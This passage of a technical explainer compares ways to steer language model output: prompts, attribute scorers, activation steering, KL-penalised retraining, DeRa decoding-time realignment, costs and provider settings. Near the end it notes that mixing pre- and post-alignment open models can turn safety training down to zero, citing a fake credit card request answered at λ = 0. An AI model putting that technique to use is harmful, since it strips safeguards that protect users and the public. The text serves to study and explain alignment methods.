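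The score can also prevent the quotation from starting. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to opening a quotation and 0.4 to a summary such as "The customer was unhappy". Because the quotation is likely to contain an insult, a good scorer might give the first option 0.15 and the second 0.95. At γ = 2, the chance of a quotation falls to under 4%. A scorer that accounts for text further ahead makes this problem worse.

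A probability floor like the one Stutz and colleagues used would protect this quotation. With a floor of 0.05, "idiot" is the only candidate left in the table, so the score can't change the choice. But the floor would also protect an insult in the reply if the model gave it as high a probability. The developer could instead train the scorer on complaint records, with accurate quotations labelled acceptable. A scorer like TRACE's couldn't learn this distinction, because it gives each word a fixed weight.

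A prompt can state the exception in two sentences: "Always be polite to the customer. In the complaint record, quote the customer's exact words, including any insults." A capable model will usually follow both instructions, but it could make mistakes. It might make the record polite too, changing "lazy idiot" to "unsatisfactory driver", much as a request for harder text also produced more formal text. After thirty abusive messages, its replies might turn sarcastic. If a customer writes, "The record should state that your driver is an idiot", the model might record this as the company's own statement, without quotation marks. The operator couldn't find these mistakes by reading the prompt and would need to test for them.

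### When to use both

The two methods combine easily, because the prompt changes the model's probabilities before the score adjusts them. Suppose the model on its own gives an insult a probability of 0.50, and a prompt lowers this to 0.02. If the alternatives score nine times as high as the insult, γ = 1 lowers it further to about 0.002. Without the prompt, the operator would need a γ of about 2.8 for the same result, which would do more harm to fluency and to legitimate uses of the word.

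The best measurements of a combination come from activation steering. Heyman and Vandeputte gave four models formatting instructions, with and without one of their trained add-ons:

| Model | Instructions followed, prompt only | With steering added | Coherence, prompt only | With steering added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
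| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |

Every model followed more instructions when prompting and steering were combined. The model that was best at following prompts gained the least and lost almost no coherence, so stronger models may have less to gain from steering. Using a contrasting prompt to exaggerate the effect of the original also has the appeal of needing no labels.

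Ashok and Póczos didn't test an instruction together with an attribute score, so the case for combining them is partly an inference. The case seems strongest when a scorer can recognise the attribute from the text, slips are damaging, and users have a reason to provoke them. Insults in customer service are a good example. For a rule that depends on the facts of the situation, such as when to apologise, a score would mostly add errors.

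The delivery company's program should ask for the reply and the record separately. It can generate the reply with the prompt and a moderate γ, then set γ to zero for the record. The program must set γ according to which text it requested, not according to quotation marks in the text. Otherwise a customer could get an insult into the reply by asking the assistant to quote one. The program can then check that the quoted words appear in the customer's message. Better still, it can copy them from the message, so that neither the prompt nor the score can change them.

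## What each method costs and what access it needs

A prompt takes almost no effort to write, but the model has to process it on every request. A scorer takes more work to set up, and it usually adds computation for every word of every answer. The choice also depends on who runs the model, because a company that rents one through a provider often can't read or adjust its next-token probabilities.

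### Five kinds of cost

Labelling text is often the largest cost of preparing a scorer. TRACE needed about 300 questions and answers for each character, while SteerLM used nearly 400,000 conversations. If human raters charge 50 cents per text, 10,000 labels cost $5,000. GPT-6.2 Sol could produce the same number for $18 at the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, which are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. This assumes that each text has 300 tokens, the rating instructions have 500, and the model replies with a score and a reason in 20 tokens. Paying people to check 500 of those labels would add $250.

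Training a small scorer is cheap, and so is a short round of fine-tuning. OpenAI charges existing customers $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4.1, so one pass through 10,000 examples of 500 tokens costs $125. Pretraining costs far more. Sam and colleagues trained each of their small models on 600 billion tokens, 120,000 times as many as in the fine-tuning example. Adding a politeness tag during pretraining is therefore practical only for a developer who was going to pretrain a model anyway and pays extra only for the tagging.

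Some methods also need extra computation for each generated token. Using contrasting prompts roughly doubles the computation per token. Among methods that use a separate scorer, TRACE adds about 20%, while DExperts takes two to three times as long as the plain model. A second head like Director's adds only one more layer.

Prompts add input tokens instead, and in a conversation the program resends the instruction at every turn. Providers can reduce this cost by storing intermediate results that the model computes while reading a prompt. OpenAI stores these results for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another request starts with exactly the same text. For GPT-6.2 Sol, storing an opening costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse within the next 30 minutes costs 0.05 times the normal price.

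Finally, the methods differ in how much time and money it takes to change a setting. An operator can change γ between two words without altering the text, so the stored results stay valid. Editing an instruction at the start of a conversation invalidates the stored results for everything after it. For a 50,000-token conversation, processing and storing the text again would cost about 12.5 cents on the next request, compared with half a cent to reuse the stored results. Models from GPT-6.2 onwards can place one type of instruction after the conversation. The operator can then change it without invalidating the results stored for the conversation, but pays the full input price for the instruction on every request.

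| Method | Labels | Training | Extra work per generated token | Extra input | Changing the strength | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | None | None | The instruction | Edit the words | Text only |
| Prompt contrast | None | None | About double | The instruction | Change a number | Next-token probabilities |
| Separate scorer | Hundreds of texts or more | A small model | From 20% to several times as much | None | Change a number | Next-token probabilities |
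| Second head | Thousands of texts | The head, usually with the model | One extra layer | None | Change a number | Weights |
| Requested levels | Thousands of graded answers | Fine-tuning | None | A line of scores | Edit the scores | Weights or a fine-tuning service |
| Pretraining tags | The whole training set, labelled by a program | Pretraining | None, unless a search reads the tag | One tag | Switch tags, or retrain for a new cutoff | Control of pretraining |
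| Ordinary retraining | Example answers or ranked pairs | Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | None | None | Train again | Weights or a fine-tuning service |

### When a scorer is cheaper than an instruction

Suppose an operator can get the same behaviour from a 500-token instruction or from a scorer that needs $5,000 of labels and adds 20% to the cost of each generated token. This example uses GPT-6.2 Sol's prices to approximate the cost of running a comparable model, since OpenAI doesn't let customers attach their own scorers to GPT-6.2 Sol.

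Over a million requests, a 500-token instruction priced at $2 per million tokens costs $1,000 without reuse and $50 with reuse. The scorer costs 20% of $10, or $2, for every million tokens written. Over a million requests, that comes to $2 for each token in the average answer.

| Average answer | Scorer, per million requests | Requests to repay the labels, without reuse | Requests to repay the labels, with reuse |
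|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | $40 | 5.2 million | 500 million |
| 100 tokens | $200 | 6.3 million | Never |
| 300 tokens | $600 | 12.5 million | Never |
| 500 tokens or more | $1,000 or more | Never | Never |

Without reuse, the scorer costs less to run than prompting whenever the answer is shorter than the instruction. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and the scorer adds a fifth to the cost of each output token, so scoring an answer token costs the same as reading an instruction token. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same ratio at four times the price, so the break-even answer length is still 500 tokens, but the savings cover the cost of the labels in a quarter as many requests. With reuse, the break-even length drops to 25 tokens, about one sentence.

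Request volume matters just as much. A small business with 10,000 requests a month and 100-token answers would save $8 a month by using the scorer, so it would need 52 years to recover the $5,000. If a language model did the labelling for $18, that would fall to just over two months. Cheaper labels don't help, however, when the instruction costs less to run than the scorer.

OpenAI stores the opening of a prompt for reuse only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long. A 500-token instruction qualifies if it comes with enough other fixed text, such as tool descriptions or a returns policy. An operator with nothing else to include can lengthen the instruction to 1,024 tokens with useful examples. This becomes cheaper than sending the short version by the third request within the storage period. Once many requests share the longer prompt, it costs about $102 per million requests, which puts the crossing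 point at 51 tokens.

Two of these assumptions favour the scorer. The first is that it replaces the whole instruction, but real instructions often contain facts and exceptions that no tone scorer could learn. The second is that it runs only on the visible answer. Many current models write hidden reasoning first, and running the scorer during 1,000 tokens of reasoning would add $2,000 per million requests. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to choose a scorer, except when generating very large numbers of very short answers.

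Retraining can remove the need for an instruction in the prompt without adding any work per token. OpenAI reported that the job site Indeed cut its prompt tokens by 80% by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to write explanations of job recommendations. Indeed went from sending fewer than a million messages a month to about 20 million. If retraining used the same labels as the scorer and training cost $125, it would repay its cost after 5.1 million requests without reuse, whatever the length of the answers. The drawback is that retraining fixes the strength of the attribute.

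### Retraining as one setting of the dial

Reinforcement learning and decoding with a score can aim at exactly the same distribution of texts. Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn a higher reward, and developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over texts the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical. β sets how much the penalty counts.

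Let π₀ be the original model's probability for a whole text, π the new model's, and *r* the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible new model is

π*(text) = π₀(text) × exp(*r*(text)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two steps. Solving this equation for the reward gives *r* = β log(π*/π₀) + β log *Z*. Putting that into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

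objective = β log *Z* − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that this result was already known in related fields, and uses it to simulate reinforcement learning for agents whose inner workings can't be accessed.

Now let the reward be the log of the attribute score, *r* = log P(attribute | text). Then exp(*r*/β) is P(attribute | text)^(1/β), and

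π*(text) ∝ π₀(text) × P(attribute | text)^(1/β)

This is the steering formula with γ = 1/β, applied to whole texts. A penalty of β = 1 gives γ = 1, which is Bayes' rule, and β = 0.5 gives γ = 2.

The message about Sam shows what the penalty does. Treat the three versions, ending in "idiot", "colleague" and "friend", as complete texts with the same probabilities and scores as before, and set β = 1:

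| Model | Average reward | Divergence from the original | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | −1.19 | 0 | −1.19 |
| Bayes' rule (0.10, 0.53, 0.37) | −0.30 | 0.37 | −0.67 |
| Always "friend" | −0.05 | 1.61 | −1.66 |

Always writing "friend" earns the highest reward, but the penalty makes it worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. Without the penalty, training would push the model to write only "friend". Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward function, because a plain reward does not encourage variety.

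They also distinguish choosing a target from reaching it. Retraining looks for weights that come close to the target distribution π*, while decoding methods leave the weights alone and try to draw texts from π* directly. An operator who gets bad results from either may have chosen the wrong target, perhaps because the scorer is biased, or may have failed to reach the right one. Switching from retraining to decoding fixes only the second problem. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the same view to conditional training.

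The equation γ = 1/β is exact only for the ideal model. Token-by-token steering differs from whole-text weighting at any γ other than 1, and a trained network only approximates π*. The equation also requires the reward to be a log probability. Most reward models produce scores on an arbitrary scale, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a published β = 0.1 doesn't mean γ = 10.

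The length of training can matter as much as β. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the original. At the same distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the quality that the score was supposed to measure. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing such settings. A developer who wants a different strength therefore has to train and test another model, whereas an operator with a scorer can test ten values of γ in an afternoon.

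### Changing the penalty after training

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to put the dial back. Their method, DeRa, runs the original model and the retrained one side by side:

new probability ∝ P(token | text so far, original) × [P(token | text so far, retrained) / P(token | text so far, original)]^λ

At λ = 0 this is the original model, and at λ = 1 it is the retrained one. Any other value approximates a model trained with a penalty of β/λ. The method needs no scorer because the ratio between the two models' probabilities already contains the reward. If the retrained model gives "idiot", "colleague" and "friend" probabilities of 0.10, 0.53 and 0.37, then λ = 0.5 gives about 0.25, 0.45 and 0.31, and λ = 2 gives 0.01, 0.57 and 0.42, the same as γ = 2 in the original example. The program only has to add the two models' logits, weighting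 the retrained model's by λ and the original's by 1 − λ.

To test whether DeRa matches retraining, Liu and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1, then compared DeRa at six values of λ with models retrained at the matching penalties. A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa and retraining won about equally often, even at λ = 10, well outside the range between the two models DeRa combines. DeRa's results also suggested that the original penalty had been too strong, and the retrained models' results confirmed this.

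High settings of λ caused the familiar problem of garbled text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight chatbot, gave instructions at λ = 0 and a firm warning at λ = 1, but ran words together at λ = 10. In another test, PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments about student debt into prose without adding anything. It invented a claim about low-income borrowers at a very low λ, did the task properly at λ = 2, and copied the arguments word for word with stray characters between them at λ = 5.

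DeRa doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the weights of the two models avoids this but gave worse results. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find a good alignment strength and then retraining once at that strength, which is probably its best use when one setting will suit everyone. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) looks for a way to keep the strength adjustable within a single model, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) covers adjustments both during training and during text generation.

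Developers of open models often release versions from before and after alignment training, and anyone can combine the two. That lets an operator make an overcautious chatbot refuse less often. It also lets someone turn the safety training down to zero, as the credit card example shows.

### What customers can see and set

Customers of a hosted model depend on the settings the provider offers. OpenAI and Google document several that look like attribute scores, but most of them don't steer the model's output.

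| Setting | What the customer controls | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Token biases (OpenAI) | A number from −100 to 100 for chosen tokens | Steers, with a fixed list of tokens |
| Repetition penalties (OpenAI) | A number from −2 to 2 | Steers, by counting earlier tokens |
| Token probabilities (OpenAI) | Whether to see up to 20 candidates per position | None |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | Report scores or block | None, or filters |
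| Safety settings (Google) | A threshold for each category of harm | Filters |
| Verbosity (OpenAI) | Low, medium or high | Changes length by an undisclosed method |
| Personality and style (OpenAI) | Written instructions | Prompting |

Token biases come closest to the steering formula. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the program adds the customer's number to a token's logit before sampling. A bias equal to γ times the log of a token's score has the same effect as steering. At γ = 1, the scores from the message about Sam give biases of −2.3 for "idiot", −0.1 for "colleague" and −0.05 for "friend". But the biases stay the same throughout the answer, so "idiot" gets −2.3 even in a complaint record that has to quote it. The repetition penalties do change with the text so far, but they depend only on which tokens it contains and how often.

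A customer who can see the 20 most likely tokens has about as many candidates as a scorer needs. If the service lets a program continue an unfinished answer, the program could in principle request one token at a time, reweight the candidates, and send the chosen one back with the next request. This would be very wasteful, because for a 500-token prompt and a 300-token answer, the model would have to read about 195,000 input tokens instead of 500.

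Some of the strongest models don't give developers even token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them, along with temperature settings, unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. OpenAI doesn't list token biases among the settings to remove, but it warns that support varies between models, so an operator would have to test them.

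Google's safety ratings are learned scores with adjustable thresholds, which its testing website presents as sliders. They rate finished or partly finished text for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. Google's *Safety and content filters* states that the filters don't directly influence the model's behaviour, and that a blocked response gives the model no feedback. In Google's example, a developer tells Gemini to be "as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The harassment filter rates the result 0.72 and returns nothing at the strictest threshold, whereas a steering score would have produced a milder list.

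Google Cloud's adjustable safety filters can use both the probability that a text is harmful and the severity of the harm. The Gemini API's filters, described in Google's *Safety settings*, block by probability alone. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second more severe. Both sets of adjustable filters are off by default on recent models. OpenAI's moderation setting similarly scores text by category and either reports the scores or blocks the text.

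OpenAI doesn't disclose how the verbosity setting works. It could be a hidden instruction, a level that the model learned to follow in training, or an adjustment during decoding. For models before GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that the shortest prompt it can store varies with several settings, including verbosity. This is a small clue that the setting may change the hidden instructions that OpenAI places before the customer's own. OpenAI confirms that changing the reasoning effort can rewrite those instructions. Its guide to GPT-6 lists no setting for personality or writing style, but gives sample prompts for developers to adapt.

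OpenAI is also ending customers' access to retraining. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on May 7, 2026. Those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2, and the remaining customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

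An operator who wants to supply a scorer therefore needs a model with downloadable weights, or a host willing to run the scorer. Ordinary software for running such models already exposes what the scorer needs. For example, NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* lists TensorRT LLM options that return the logits for every generated token, which are enough for a separate scorer or a contrasting prompt. Other options return the internal states that a second head would read, though the available states depend on the model. All of these options are off by default. The operator then also pays for the hardware, including when it is idle.
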